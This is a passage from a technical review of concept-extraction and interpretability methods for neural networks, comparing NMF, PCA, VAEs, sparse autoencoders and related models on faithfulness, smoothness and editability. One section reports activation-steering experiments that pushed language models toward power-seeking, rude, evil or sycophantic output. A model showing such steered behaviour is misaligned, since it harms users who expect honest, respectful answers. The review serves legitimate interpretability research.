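It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the new term. In an appendix, the FACE team varied *λ* on ImageNet and found the same average KL, 0.302, for every value from 10⁻²⁵ to 10⁻⁵. At 10⁻²⁵ the term has practically no influence, so the method is in effect ordinary NMF with FACE's starting values and training procedure. Larger values of *λ* made the KL worse, which suggests that the optimisation was failing. The team used 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet when it tested different numbers of units.

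The starting values may matter more than the KL term. For the class "golf", switching from random starting values to ones based on the SVD reduced the KL from 1.49 to 0.09. But replacing the KL term with the squared error of the class scores made the results somewhat worse, so the choice of term did seem to matter in that test. It would help to compare FACE with NMF that uses the same starting values but no prediction term.

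The FACE team did not ask people to judge the units, and they acknowledge that the new term could make the units easier or harder to interpret. For pictures of people with grey hair, CRAFT highlights the hair, ICE the forehead, and FACE the facial features. The team conclude that the network relies on facial features. Better agreement with the network's predictions can't establish this, because different sets of units can produce the same output.

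### What happens when a unit is removed?

An intervention can test units separately. Deletion tests, for example, remove units in order of their stated importance. On one such test, using ImageNet and ResNet-34, FACE scored 0.891, CRAFT 0.752 and ICE 0.484. A higher score means that accuracy fell faster.

Deletion can reveal differences that agreement with the output misses. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) compares the methods on photographs of the retina. All of them reached at least 99% accuracy on the rebuilt activations, but the deletion scores were 0.863 for FACE, 0.850 for CRAFT and 0.455 for ICE. The researchers also tested their own method, which ties the units to descriptions in words. Removing this link left accuracy unchanged but reduced the deletion score from 0.902 to 0.507.

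At the last layer, however, deleting an NMF unit tells us little new about the network, because the class score falls by exactly the unit's own contribution, which we can already calculate. Fel and colleagues use this fact to prove that several importance measures are optimal for deletion tests at this layer, because they rank units by these contributions. The proof works for any set of directions, including meaningless ones, so an optimal ranking doesn't make the units themselves faithful.

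At earlier layers, deletion could reveal something new, but it can also produce activations that the network has never encountered. Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests partly for this reason. A non-linear network may behave unpredictably on such activations, so a drop in the class score could mean that the unit was important or only that the activations were unfamiliar. Deleting parts of images causes the same problem. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes one remedy, ROAR, which retrains the model on images with the parts removed. A later method, ROAD, fills in the gaps instead, because the shape of the deleted region can reveal the class.

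Setting a unit to zero also means something different for each method. For NMF, it removes the unit completely. If fur is the only thing at a position, deleting it leaves an activation of all zeros, which may never occur in a real image. For PCA, a score of zero means the average. In the earlier four-activation example, deleting PCA's first direction from double-strength fur, (4, 0, 2), leaves about (2.07, 1.15, 1.61). This halves the fur and introduces more than half a unit of grass. For a VAE latent, zero is the most likely value under the prior, so setting it to zero makes the latent typical instead of removing a concept. Deletion scores for PCA, NMF and a VAE would therefore be hard to compare.

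Swapping values between images avoids having to choose a value that means "absent". *Why Fake?* (2026), a study of deepfake detectors, inserted the concept scores from one image into the representation of another. In 87.34% of cases, the detector's prediction then matched its prediction for the image that supplied the scores. The combination of one image's scores with the rest of another's representation could still be unusual. Because the test replaces all the scores together, it supports the faithfulness of the units as a group. Testing a single unit would require swapping only that unit's score.

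An intervention that adds a concept must also use the right direction. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, distinguish the direction that detects a concept from the one that adds it. In the fur and grass example, a detector for fur that ignores grass points along about (0.42, −0.08, 0.17), while adding fur means moving along (2, 0, 1). Adding one unit of fur by moving along the detector's direction would also remove 0.2 units of grass. This is another reason to change a VAE's latent and decode the result instead of using the encoder's weights as directions.

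Editing the image itself avoids many of these problems, though the edit has to look realistic. To check FACE's explanation of the grey-hair classifier, an experimenter could change the hair colour while leaving the face alone, then change the facial features while keeping the hair grey. If the network relies mainly on the face, changing the facial features should affect its prediction more than changing the hair colour.

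## Does a smooth latent space help?

Editing a unit is a fair test of a network only if the network could produce the edited activation. This is a good reason to want a smooth latent space, but "smooth" can mean either that nearby codes decode to similar activations or that codes between two real ones decode to plausible activations.

PCA and NMF already satisfy the first claim. Their decoders are weighted sums, so when the code moves in a straight line at a steady speed, the rebuilt activation does too. A VAE can't improve on that, but it might do better on plausibility. Halfway between two codes, PCA and NMF return the average of the two rebuilt activations, which the network may never produce. Hénaff and Simoncelli (2015) explain in *Geodesics of learned representations* that because a network's layers are non-linear, there may be no image that produces a given point on the straight line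 between two activations.

### A quarter circle of activations

Suppose one channel responds to the side of a dog's head and another to the front. As the head turns, the activation moves along a quarter circle from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so every real activation has length 1. The midpoint of the straight line between these ends, (0.5, 0.5), has length 0.71 and lies 0.29 inside the arc. NMF with two units and PCA with two directions both reconstruct every activation on the arc exactly, but if we average the codes for the two ends and decode the average, both give (0.5, 0.5).

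A curved decoder needs only one latent, running from 0 to 1:

*f*(*z*) = (cos(π*z*/2), sin(π*z*/2))

At *z* = 0.5 the decoder returns (0.71, 0.71), which is on the arc. Reconstruction error would barely show the difference, because one PCA direction accounts for 96% of the variance along the arc.

The drawback of staying on the arc is that the unit's direction changes along the way. At *z* = 0, raising the latent moves the activation towards (0, 1), which adds the front view. At *z* = 1, it moves the activation towards (−1, 0), which removes the side view. These directions are at right angles, so no single concept activation vector (CAV) describes the unit. People might still easily recognise it as "the head turning", so a unit can be meaningful without a CAV.

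The importance of a curved path is harder to summarise because the class score can rise and fall along it. For a class with weights of (1, 1), the score rises from 1 to 1.41 as the head turns halfway, then falls back to 1. The score stays at 1 along the straight path, which misses the rise that real pictures of half-turned heads produce.

At the last block of ResNet-50, however, a point inside the arc would not disrupt the classifier. The classifier uses only the average over positions, and images with (1, 0) at some positions and (0, 1) at others regularly produce averages like (0.5, 0.5). Implausible activations should matter more at earlier layers.

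### How training fills the space between codes, and where it fails

The noise in a VAE's codes encourages smoothness. During training, the decoder has to rebuild an activation from any code near the encoder's mean. If its output jumped from (1, 0) to (0, 1) within that range, some sampled codes would fall on the wrong side of the jump and give a squared error of 2. The curved decoder above changes gradually, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds a squared error of only about 0.025.

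Noise alone would not make the latent space smooth, because the encoder could shrink the noise to almost nothing or move the codes so far apart that it no longer mattered. The KL penalty increases the loss in both cases. It also penalises any mismatch between the overall distribution of codes and the prior, which discourages large gaps between codes. If the codes are close together, a point between two of them is probably close to the code of another real activation.

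A VAE's latent space can still have gaps. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* (2024) describes the "hole problem", in which the prior gives a high probability to regions that the encoder rarely uses. Suppose the codes for fur cluster around −2 and those for grass around 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The midpoint, 0, is the most likely code under the prior, but it is 20 standard deviations from either cluster, so the decoder almost never receives it in training. *Taming VAEs* (Rezende and Viola, 2018) shows that the training objective does not constrain the decoder's output in such a region.

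If real activations form two separate clusters with nothing between them, any continuous path from one to the other passes through activations that the network doesn't produce, whichever decoder is used.

Blurring is the opposite failure, in which the decoder averages activations whose codes overlap. If only the codes for (1, 0) and (0, 1) overlap at some point, the output there is (0.5, 0.5), which the curved decoder should avoid. If the overlapping codes are spread evenly over 30° of the arc, the average has length 0.99, which is nearly right. If they are spread evenly over the whole arc, it has length 0.90.

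Reducing the noise lessens the blurring but can make the gaps worse. *Improving Variational Autoencoders with Density Gap-based Regularization* (2022) reports that, in VAEs trained on text, the hole problem appeared when researchers applied existing remedies for posterior collapse, but not in ordinary VAEs. An analyst who uses these remedies to get more informative units could therefore lose some of the smoothness.

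With too little noise, the decoder's output can also change abruptly. Rezende and Viola analysed a VAE with unlimited capacity that learns its decoder noise, and found that this noise shrinks to zero. In the best solution, the latent space divides into tiles of equal probability, one for each training example, and the decoder returns that example everywhere within its tile. Every code therefore decodes to a real activation, but the output jumps wherever a path between two codes crosses into another tile.

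Real VAEs can behave somewhat like this. Berthelot, Raffel and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Interpolation in Autoencoders via an Adversarial Regularizer*, tested several autoencoders on small pictures of a line pointing outwards from the centre. Only the line's angle varied, so the pictures formed a closed loop, much like the quarter circle. They encoded two pictures, decoded the points between the codes, and measured how close the results were to real pictures and how steadily the angle changed. The VAE scored very well on realism but very poorly on steadiness, because the angles of its in-between lines didn't follow a smooth or short path.

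*Autoencoder Image Interpolation by Shaping the Latent Space* (2020) describes a similar problem with photographs of objects, where a *β*-VAE's in-between images changed abruptly and had small artefacts. These results show that smoothness needs to be measured even when a VAE models its data well, but they come from images, so they don't show how a VAE would behave on a layer's activations.

### What to measure

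The most direct measure of smoothness is the decoder's Jacobian, *J*, the table of how much each channel changes with each latent. *Latent Space Oddity* (2017) uses it this way and also to define distances in the latent space. A small step *d* from a code moves the activation by about ‖*Jd*‖, where *J* is evaluated at that code. *J* is the same everywhere for PCA and NMF, but it can vary for a VAE, where a sudden increase in ‖*Jd*‖ along a path would indicate a jump.

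An experimenter can measure the length of a whole path by dividing it into small steps, decoding the code at each step and adding up the distances between successive activations. Comparing this length with the straight-line distance between the two end activations shows how much the path bends. Checking whether the activations are plausible requires a different measure, such as the distance from each decoded point to the nearest real activation. Fel and colleagues used this distance to calculate the out-of-distribution scores for PCA and NMF.

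The quarter circle shows why one number is not enough. The table compares four ways to decode a path from (1, 0) to (0, 1) in ten equal steps of the code.

| Decoder | Path length | Largest step | Greatest distance from the arc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.41 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Arc | 1.57 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Jump from one end to the other | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Collapsed VAE, always returning the average | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

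Path length does not distinguish the straight line from the jump, nor does distance from the arc distinguish the jump from the smooth curve. The collapsed VAE is perfectly smooth and comes closer to real activations than the straight line does, although it contains no information. Any test of smoothness should therefore include the reconstruction error.

A straight line in a VAE's latent space needn't be the shortest path along the surface the VAE has learned. *On Linear Interpolation in the Latent Space of Deep Generative Models* (2021) compares straight lines with shorter curves found from the Jacobian, though its method doesn't guarantee the shortest possible curve. But *The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) found that VAEs trained on faces and on photographs of street numbers learned surfaces with surprisingly little curvature, so straight latent paths were close to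 the shortest ones. This makes interpolation easier but weakens the case for a VAE, because PCA can also represent a nearly flat surface.

None of these measurements seems to have been made for a VAE fitted to a convolutional layer. The smooth heatmaps that Akpudo and colleagues show can't replace them, because a heatmap shows one unit's scores at different positions in one image. It can look smooth or patchy regardless of how smoothly the decoder's output changes between two codes.

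### Are convolutional activations curved?

There is better evidence about the activations themselves. *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) estimates how many numbers it takes to specify a point among a network's activations. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) illustrates the idea with a spiral winding through ten dimensions. PCA needs several directions to describe the spiral, but one number, the distance along it, locates any point.

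Ansuini and colleagues estimated the dimension of the surface on which activations lie by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. These distances tend to be almost equal when the dimension is high, so their ratio can be used to estimate the dimension even if the surface curves. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an older CNN, the estimate was about 18, whereas PCA needed about 200 directions to account for 90% of the variance.

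They also generated artificial Gaussian data with the same covariance as the activations. The estimate for these data was about a hundred times larger, so the low figure was not just an effect of the covariance or the method. This is good evidence that the activations have non-linear structure, which a VAE with a few dozen latents might use. However, each data point described a whole image, while concept methods usually work with activations at single positions.

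In *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, Kaufman and Azencot (2023) directly measured how sharply the surface bends in 12 VGG and ResNet classifiers trained on small photographs. For each image, they made 1,024 slightly altered copies, ran them through the network and fitted a curved surface to the resulting activations. Average curvature was roughly 0.1 through most of the network and rose sharply, to the order of 1, only at the output layer. The gap between the two kinds of dimension did not rise and fall with the curvature from layer to layer, so the gap between 18 and 200 doesn't show how sharply the surface bends.

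The quarter circle has a curvature of 1, and a curvature of 0.1 is that of a circle of radius 10. A straight line would stay close to such a curve over short distances. This suggests that PCA and NMF may lose little by ignoring curvature at the layers where concept methods are usually applied. But the measured curvature is an average over all the directions in which the surface could bend, and small bends in many directions can add up. The altered copies also stay very close to each original image, so they can't show what happens over a change as large as a head turning.

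Hénaff and Simoncelli tested larger changes. They took an image and a copy shifted by 8 pixels, rotated by 4° or enlarged by 10%, and searched for a series of images whose VGG activations ran as straight as possible from one to the other. The middle image looked like a double exposure. If straight paths corresponded to real changes, it would have shown the object partway through the shift, rotation or enlargement. When they replaced the network's max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region, with a smoother kind of pooling, the series followed the real change closely.

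So how well a straight path works depends on the network's design. The double exposures also show that an activation should not count as plausible just because some image could produce it, since that image may not resemble any ordinary photograph.

One way to check is to turn activations back into pictures. *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (2015) describes networks trained to do this for AlexNet, another early CNN, and applies them to points between two images' activations. The researchers also made random activations by drawing each channel's value separately from its distribution in real activations. The resulting pictures had low contrast, perhaps because drawing the values separately ignored how the channels vary together. A decoded activation can therefore have a normal value in every channel and still be abnormal as a whole.

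### Curved paths in language models

Researchers have tested the benefits of plausible activations more thoroughly in language models, which they can steer by adding a vector to the activations during text generation. A vector for "positive sentiment", for example, makes the text more cheerful. If the vector is too large, the text often becomes repetitive, perhaps because the activations no longer resemble real ones.

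Raval, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Curveball Steering*, fitted several VAEs to a language model's activations and used their Jacobians to find the shortest paths between pairs of codes. They divided the length of each path by the distance between the two codes, and took ratios far from 1 as evidence that the activation space is curved. Such ratios don't establish curvature, because they also depend on the scale of the latent space. For the quarter circle, the ratio is 1.57 if the latent runs from 0 to 1, but 0.157 if it runs from 0 to 10. A linear decoder that triples every distance would give a ratio of 3 with no curvature. Dividing by the distance between the decoded activations instead would remove this dependence on scale.

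Their steering experiments are more informative. When they divided one set of activations into clusters, the best steering direction for each cluster differed substantially from the best direction for the whole set. We would expect this if the activations lay on a curved surface, although separate clusters on a flat surface could produce it too. They then steered along curved paths, using a non-linear version of PCA instead of a VAE. On a small Llama model, this raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for a straight path. But for rudeness, the straight path did better, raising the score by 85.7 points out of 100, compared with 26.1 for the curved path. Curved paths therefore seem to work better than straight ones for some concepts and worse for others.

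### Correcting edited activations

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, kept the straight edit and corrected the result afterwards. They collected one billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama language model as it read web pages, then trained a diffusion model on them. Such a model learns to remove noise. Training mixes a real activation *a* with random noise *ε*,

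*a*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*a* + *tε*

and a neural network learns to predict *ε* − *a* from the mixture. Starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time, the trained model can generate new activations. They called it a Generative Latent Prior (GLP).

After adding the steering vector, they corrected the edit by mixing the result half and half with noise and using the GLP to remove the noise in 20 steps. The noise hides fine detail, including anything the edit made abnormal, and the GLP fills in detail typical of real activations. Enough of the edited activation survives to preserve its meaning.

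Another language model scored the text for fluency and for how strongly it expressed the intended concept. The correction improved the trade-off between the two for 500 directions taken from an SAE, and for vectors that made the model evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. In examples with the evil vector, text steered at strength 3 with the correction was as fluent as text steered at strength 2 without it, though both scored only 34 out of 100.

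A similar test steered the model toward positive sentiment. Without the correction, the model continued "as a young child" by repeating that the narrator had been a very good student. With the correction, it wrote an ordinary sentence about a story that had fascinated the narrator, even though the steering vector was longer. The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than the average activation, and it worked better with GLPs trained using more computing power.

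Luo and colleagues also measured how realistic the generated activations were, using the Fréchet distance from real activations. The distance was 0.53 for their largest GLP on the smaller Llama model, 1.99 for an SAE's reconstructions, and 0.22 between two sets of real activations. This measure compares only averages and covariances, so Gaussian data that matched both would also score well, even though Ansuini and colleagues' test shows how different such data can be from real activations. The improvement in the text is therefore stronger evidence than this distance that the GLP learned something PCA would miss.

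### Did the model also produce better units?

Luo and colleagues tested how well each unit alone predicted whether a text had a given property, such as being about a baseball player. For each of 113 properties, they used labelled examples to choose the best unit. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the unit | Smaller Llama model | Larger Llama model |
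|---|---|---|
| GLP | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Neurons inside the Llama layer | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Channels of the layer's output | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The GLP concentrated the information about a property in one unit but didn't add information. When Luo and colleagues used all the units together, the GLP scored 0.94 on the larger model, the same as the layer's output. Its lead doesn't come simply from having more units to choose from, since it had 98,304 units on that model and the SAE had 131,072.

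This is encouraging for non-linear methods, but the units are neurons inside the denoising network, not latent coordinates, and nobody decodes an activation by changing one of them. The result is therefore not evidence that moving along an axis of a smooth latent space changes one concept. An analyst who wants a few dozen units to explain a classifier would also have to choose them from 98,304, and here they were chosen using labels.

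### What may not carry over to image classifiers

A VAE may not match a diffusion model as a corrector. *Demystifying Variational Diffusion Models* explains that diffusion models avoid the hole problem by construction, because adding enough noise turns the data into the prior. Training a VAE only encourages its codes to match the prior. The VAE would also have far less training data, since 500 images of a class gave 24,500 activations in the earlier ResNet-50 example, about 40,000 times fewer than Luo and colleagues used. Pooling all the classes would help, though many activations would come from neighbouring positions in the same image.

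The benefit may also be smaller in a convolutional network than in a language model. A language model passes an edited activation through many more layers and then takes its own output as input when generating more text, so errors can build up. After the last block of a ResNet-50, only averaging and a weighted sum remain, so editing an earlier layer would be closer to the language model case.

Luo and colleagues compared corrected edits only with uncorrected ones, so it isn't clear how much of the gain requires a diffusion model. Shrinking the edited activation to a normal length, or projecting it onto the main PCA directions, might produce some of the same gain.

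Their method steered with ordinary directions and used the generative model only to repair the result, which shows that plausibility needn't come from the units. An analyst could do the same with a CNN by editing an activation along an NMF direction and correcting it with a VAE or diffusion model. They could then compare the network's prediction from the corrected activation with its prediction for a realistically edited photograph. If corrected edits matched better than uncorrected ones, the analyst could keep NMF's units and still benefit from a non-linear model of the activations.

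## Do other latent-variable models find better units?

Many of the plain VAE's problems come from the noise in its codes, which blurs reconstructions, can permanently shut latents off, and makes it hard to use a latent for only some activations. Several newer models remove this noise or limit the damage it does, but that alone doesn't make the units readable. Readable units usually require something else, such as labelled examples or a strong preference for sparse codes. The evidence comes partly from image networks and partly from language models, whose activations may be organised differently.

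### A map that loses nothing

*A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) replaces the encoder and decoder with a single network. This network turns the 2,048 numbers that describe an image in ResNet-50 into 2,048 others, and running it backwards recovers the originals exactly.

Each block in the network leaves half of its input unchanged and uses that half to compute a scale and shift for the other half. Suppose a block receives (2, 3), keeps the 2 and adds its square to the 3, giving (2, 7). Since the 2 is still there, subtracting its square from the 7 recovers the 3. If the numbers are shuffled between blocks, a long stack of blocks can represent a complicated non-linear map.

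Even with random weights, such a network would have no reconstruction error and perfect fidelity, so neither score can show whether its outputs mean anything. Training without labels makes the outputs look like draws from a standard normal distribution. If *T* is the network and *J* is its Jacobian, it minimises the average of

½‖*T*(*a*)‖² − ln |det *J*|

The first term pulls the outputs towards zero, and the second stops the network from doing this by shrinking everything. Rotating the outputs changes neither term. An invertible network also has no noise to favour some axes over others, unlike a VAE with a diagonal posterior.

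Esser and colleagues also tested this unsupervised version on the codes of image autoencoders, which it modelled well. On photographs of faces, images decoded from its random samples had a Fréchet distance of 20.2 from real ones, compared with 44.4 for a method that used two VAEs. But to find a direction for "beard", they still had to compare faces with and without beards. Moving along that direction sometimes changed the person's apparent gender too, because the two are strongly correlated in the data.

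To get readable units, Esser and colleagues divide the outputs into groups and train with pairs of images that share a concept, such as two pictures of the same digit in different colours. The loss is lower when the "digit" group is similar for both pictures and the other groups are unrelated. A residual group holds whatever the chosen concepts leave out. If an analyst has no suitable pairs, two sketches can be enough. For "roundness", a style-transfer program altered the training images using one sketch with round curves and one with angular curves.

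The method sets the size of each group by how strongly the paired activations are correlated. In a classifier of randomly coloured digits, "digit" received 22 of the layer's 64 dimensions and "colour" received 11. In an autoencoder trained on the same images, "digit" received 12 and "colour" 19, because the autoencoder has to reproduce the colours. Rotating the 22 dimensions of the digit group among themselves still doesn't change the loss, so the unit is the whole group, not any single dimension in it.

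These groups allow a direct test of what the classifier uses. Esser and colleagues randomly changed one group, ran the invertible network backwards and passed the result to the rest of the classifier. Changing the digit group affected the predicted digit, but changing the colour group hardly did. A ResNet-50 trained on animal faces responded to roundness but not to how grey the image was. As with TCAV, though, the analyst has to think of the concept first.

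In *Making Sense of CNNs*, Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020) extended the method to the information that a layer discards, since many different images can produce the same activation. They trained a VAE on the images, then used an invertible network to split the VAE's code into a part that the activation determines and a part that it doesn't. Randomly sampling the second part gives a set of images that produce the same activation. For FaceNet, a face-recognition network, the pose varied more in images sampled for deeper layers, but glasses remained visible at every layer.

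Rombach and colleagues edited one attribute of a face at a time, decoded the edited picture and ran FaceNet on it. Changes to gender and glasses moved FaceNet's output most, which suggests that the network could fail to recognise someone who has just put on glasses. This is stronger evidence than a fidelity score because the edit happens in a realistic image. The VAE's own latents didn't need to be meaningful, because a second invertible network, trained on labelled pairs, translated them into concepts. Rombach and colleagues used labels because they considered it impossible to find such concepts reliably without supervision.

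### Sparse autoencoders keep the weighted sum

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't need labels. In the version used by Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, the weights and the rebuilt activation are

*u* = ReLU(*E*(*a* − *d*) + *e*)

*â* = *Du* + *d*

where *E* and *D* are tables of learned numbers, and *d* and *e* are constant offsets. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. The encoder is non-linear, but each column of *D* is a fixed direction, as in NMF. Unlike NMF, an SAE usually has more units than the layer has channels, so it could represent concepts in superposition.

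Stevens and colleagues gave their SAEs 24,576 units and trained them on activations from two vision transformers: CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. One CLIP unit responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to crashed cars, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. The DINOv2 unit that best matched "Brazil" responded most strongly to lamps. The researchers found these examples by looking through images, so they show how specific a unit can be but not how many of the 24,576 are readable.

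A linear decoder also makes units easy to edit. Stevens and colleagues change a weight, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. This works out as

*a*′ = *a* + *D*(*u*′ − *u*)

so switching off one unit subtracts its weight times its direction and leaves everything else in the activation alone, including whatever the SAE failed to capture. In a network that labels each part of a scene, they could suppress "sand" or "grass" without disturbing the rest.

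The main drawback of SAEs is instability. On DINOv2, the average cosine similarity between concepts from different runs was 0.54. Fel and colleagues interpret this as roughly half the concepts surviving a new random start, but the same average could arise if every direction moved by 57°, which would be no better.

Their remedy, the Archetypal SAE, requires each direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would be impractical, so they first reduce these to 32,000 cluster centres with k-means. A relaxed version lets each direction move slightly away from such an average. On DINOv2, the relaxed version accounted for 89% of the variance, about the same as the ordinary SAE, but was more stable, with a stability of 0.93.

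Some of this stability may come from the starting point. The published code starts each unit at a cluster centre, so runs with the same centres begin with the same directions. This makes the results repeatable, as an SVD start does for NMF, but does not guarantee that they are right.

The collage test gives stronger evidence that the Archetypal SAE finds better units. On ResNet-50, it correctly indicated whether an object was present 96.3% of the time, compared with 81.5% for the ordinary SAE, which scored slightly below PCA. Using averages of real activations can't fully explain the Archetypal SAE's higher score, because convex NMF also uses them and scored lower than either SAE. The encoder or the training procedure presumably matters too.

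Fel and colleagues also compared the units with ResNet-50's weights for each class. The average cosine similarity between a class's weights and the closest unit was 0.23 to 0.33 for ordinary SAEs and about 0.6 for most Archetypal SAEs. This shows that the units affect the class scores, but units that matched perfectly would only restate the classifier's weights.

### Letting a VAE switch latents off

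As described earlier, the noise in unused latents pushes a plain VAE to use the same latents for every activation. Lu and colleagues therefore changed what the decoder receives. In their model, VAEase, each latent's random draw *z* is multiplied by 1 minus its standard deviation *s*:

*z̃* = (1 − *s*)*z*

When a latent carries no information about the input, *s* is 1 and the decoder receives exactly 0. When the latent is in use, *s* is close to 0 and the latent's value passes through almost unchanged. A grass latent could then stay off wherever there is no grass, without adding to the KL penalty.

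Lu and colleagues prove that this works in an idealised case, where the data lie on several surfaces and the model has at least as many latents as the surfaces' dimensions added together. As the decoder noise approaches zero, the best VAEase solution reconstructs the data perfectly and uses the right number of latents on each surface. A plain VAE can't always do this.

They tested the result on 500,000 artificial points spread over three flat surfaces of four dimensions each. VAEase used 5, 4 and 4 latents, while the VAE used 13 on every surface, close to the three surfaces' combined total of 12 dimensions. On four curved surfaces of 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions, VAEase used 5, 5, 11 and 11 latents, and the VAE used between 17 and 21. The SAEs also used too many, but the count includes every latent used anywhere on a surface. An SAE limited to four latents per point therefore used 7 to 10 on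 each flat surface, because it didn't use the same four for every point.

The table shows the results on real data. Each cell gives the reconstruction error followed by the average number of latents in use, and lower is better for both. The top-*k* SAE keeps only the *k* largest weights for each input.

| Data | VAE | VAEase | Top-*k* SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 9.81 / 18.0 | 9.71 / 16.2 | 10.1 / 16.0 |
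| Pictures of clothing | 8.42 / 18.1 | 8.39 / 12.4 | 8.11 / 15.0 |
| Language-model activations | 48.0 / 87.9 | 39.5 / 22.5 | 45.1 / 30.0 |
| Text embeddings | 0.277 / 90.0 | 0.187 / 16.7 | 0.217 / 30.0 |

VAEase beat the plain VAE on both measures in every row. The gap was small for the images and very large for the language-model activations, which came from a layer of a Pythia model with 512 channels. The image tests used raw pixels, so it isn't clear whether the gap would be small or large for CNN activations.

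Lu and colleagues left the meaning of the latents outside the scope of their work. VAEase could identify a surface correctly, using the right number of latents, and still return axes that mix concepts.

### When noise decides which units survive

Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about a different combination, a top-*k* SAE with a VAE's random codes and KL penalty. They hoped the noise would encourage more general units. Their SAEs had 2,048 units, kept 256 at a time, and worked on the activations of a single-layer language model. They trained most versions 13 times from different random starts.

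Public code for this kind of model often fixes the variance of every latent at 1 and skips the random draw. The KL formula then reduces to ½Σ*μ*², an ordinary penalty on large weights, so the model is a top-*k* SAE with that penalty. Baker and Li confirmed this experimentally. Code for the two models initially gave different results, but the difference disappeared once five details matched, such as how the decoder's starting values were drawn. The penalty doesn't encourage general units either. It slightly favours duplicates, because splitting a weight equally between two copies of the same direction halves the penalty on it.

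With a learned variance and real sampling, the share of variance explained fell from 0.900 to 0.329. Removing the KL penalty raised it only to 0.351, so the penalty accounts for 3.9% of the drop and the sampling accounts for the rest.

The damage occurs because the program adds the noise before choosing the 256 largest values. Suppose two latents have means of 1.00 and 0.99 and the program can keep only the larger. If each receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the program keeps the wrong one 44% of the time. In the trained SAE, the gap between the 256th and 257th values was typically 0.0001, while the smallest noise that the code allowed was about 0.05. When Baker and Li ran the same token through one model twice, the two sets of 256 units had only about 50 in common, compared with the 32 that two random sets would share.

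Less noise helped, but even at the lowest setting the model explained only 0.749 of the variance. Replacing the top-*k* rule with a learned threshold for each unit didn't solve the problem. At high noise levels, far fewer units stayed on than intended, and at the lowest level the model explained 0.785 of the variance, compared with 0.921 without noise.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because the latents in VAEase don't compete with each other. VAEase's encoder computes *s* without randomness, and a small change in *s* only slightly changes what the decoder receives. In a top-*k* model, a tiny amount of noise can replace one unit with another. VAEase also learns its decoder noise, which lets the noise in active latents shrink towards zero, whereas Baker and Li's code kept it from falling below 0.05. Baker and Li suggest separating whether a unit is on from the value it takes,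 and VAEase does something similar. They mention VAEase but didn't test it, so running it on their activations would be a useful next step.

Neither study shows that combining the two models gives more meaningful units. Baker and Li applied two automatic measures of interpretability to a variational model and an ordinary SAE, both trained on Pythia activations. After allowing for the number of units in use, the variational model scored better on one measure and the ordinary SAE scored better on the other.

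### A separate linear model for each region

A model can also follow curved data without a non-linear decoder by fitting many small flat pieces. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this with a mixture of factor analysers (MFA), which divides activation space into regions and models an activation in region *k* as

*a* = *m*ₖ + *W*ₖ*z* + noise

Here *m*ₖ is the region's centre, *W*ₖ contains a few directions that apply only in that region, and *z* has a standard normal prior. This is close to running k-means and then probabilistic PCA inside each cluster, but the model learns the regions and directions together and allows a different amount of noise in each channel.

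It handles the earlier V-shaped example well. The fur activations (2, 0, 1) and (4, 0, 2) lie on either side of their centre, (3, 0, 1.5), each half of (2, 0, 1) away. The grass activations lie on either side of (0, 3, 1.5) in the same way, along their own direction. Two regions with one direction each therefore reconstruct all four points, and no unit represents fur at one end and grass at the other.

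Shafran and colleagues trained models with 1,000 to 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, on 100 million activations from each layer they studied in the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Some regions covered a broad theme such as film genres, and others a single word such as "National". In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, so one concept can take up several regions. Rotating the ten directions within a region leaves the model unchanged, so Shafran and colleagues treat the region's centre and its whole ten-dimensional subspace as the units.

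They report that 96% of an MFA's reconstruction was interpretable on average, compared with 29% for an SAE's. The figures aren't directly comparable. Each part of a reconstruction counts in proportion to its length, and the MFA has only two parts, the centre and the offset from it. If the centre has length 9 and the offset has length 1, an interpretable centre alone gives a score of 90%. The tests also differed. For the SAE, a language model judged whether each unit's existing description fitted the context, whereas people judged the MFA's offset by whether nearby activations shared a concept.

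A second benchmark gives firmer evidence because it tests what the language model does. For example, a method has to isolate the parts of an activation that encode which continent a city is in, so that changing them changes the answer. The method chooses these parts using labelled examples. Averaged over the eight combinations of task and model, the MFA scored 71.5%, PCA 64.5% and the SAE 62.8%. PCA beat the MFA in only one combination, multiple-choice questions on Llama. A supervised method averaged about 77%.

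On Gemma, the centres alone were enough for facts about continents, languages and countries. For multiple-choice questions, leaving out the local directions cut the score from 80% to 39%. Both kinds of unit therefore carried information that the language model used, but Shafran and colleagues didn't test image classifiers.

### One code at a time

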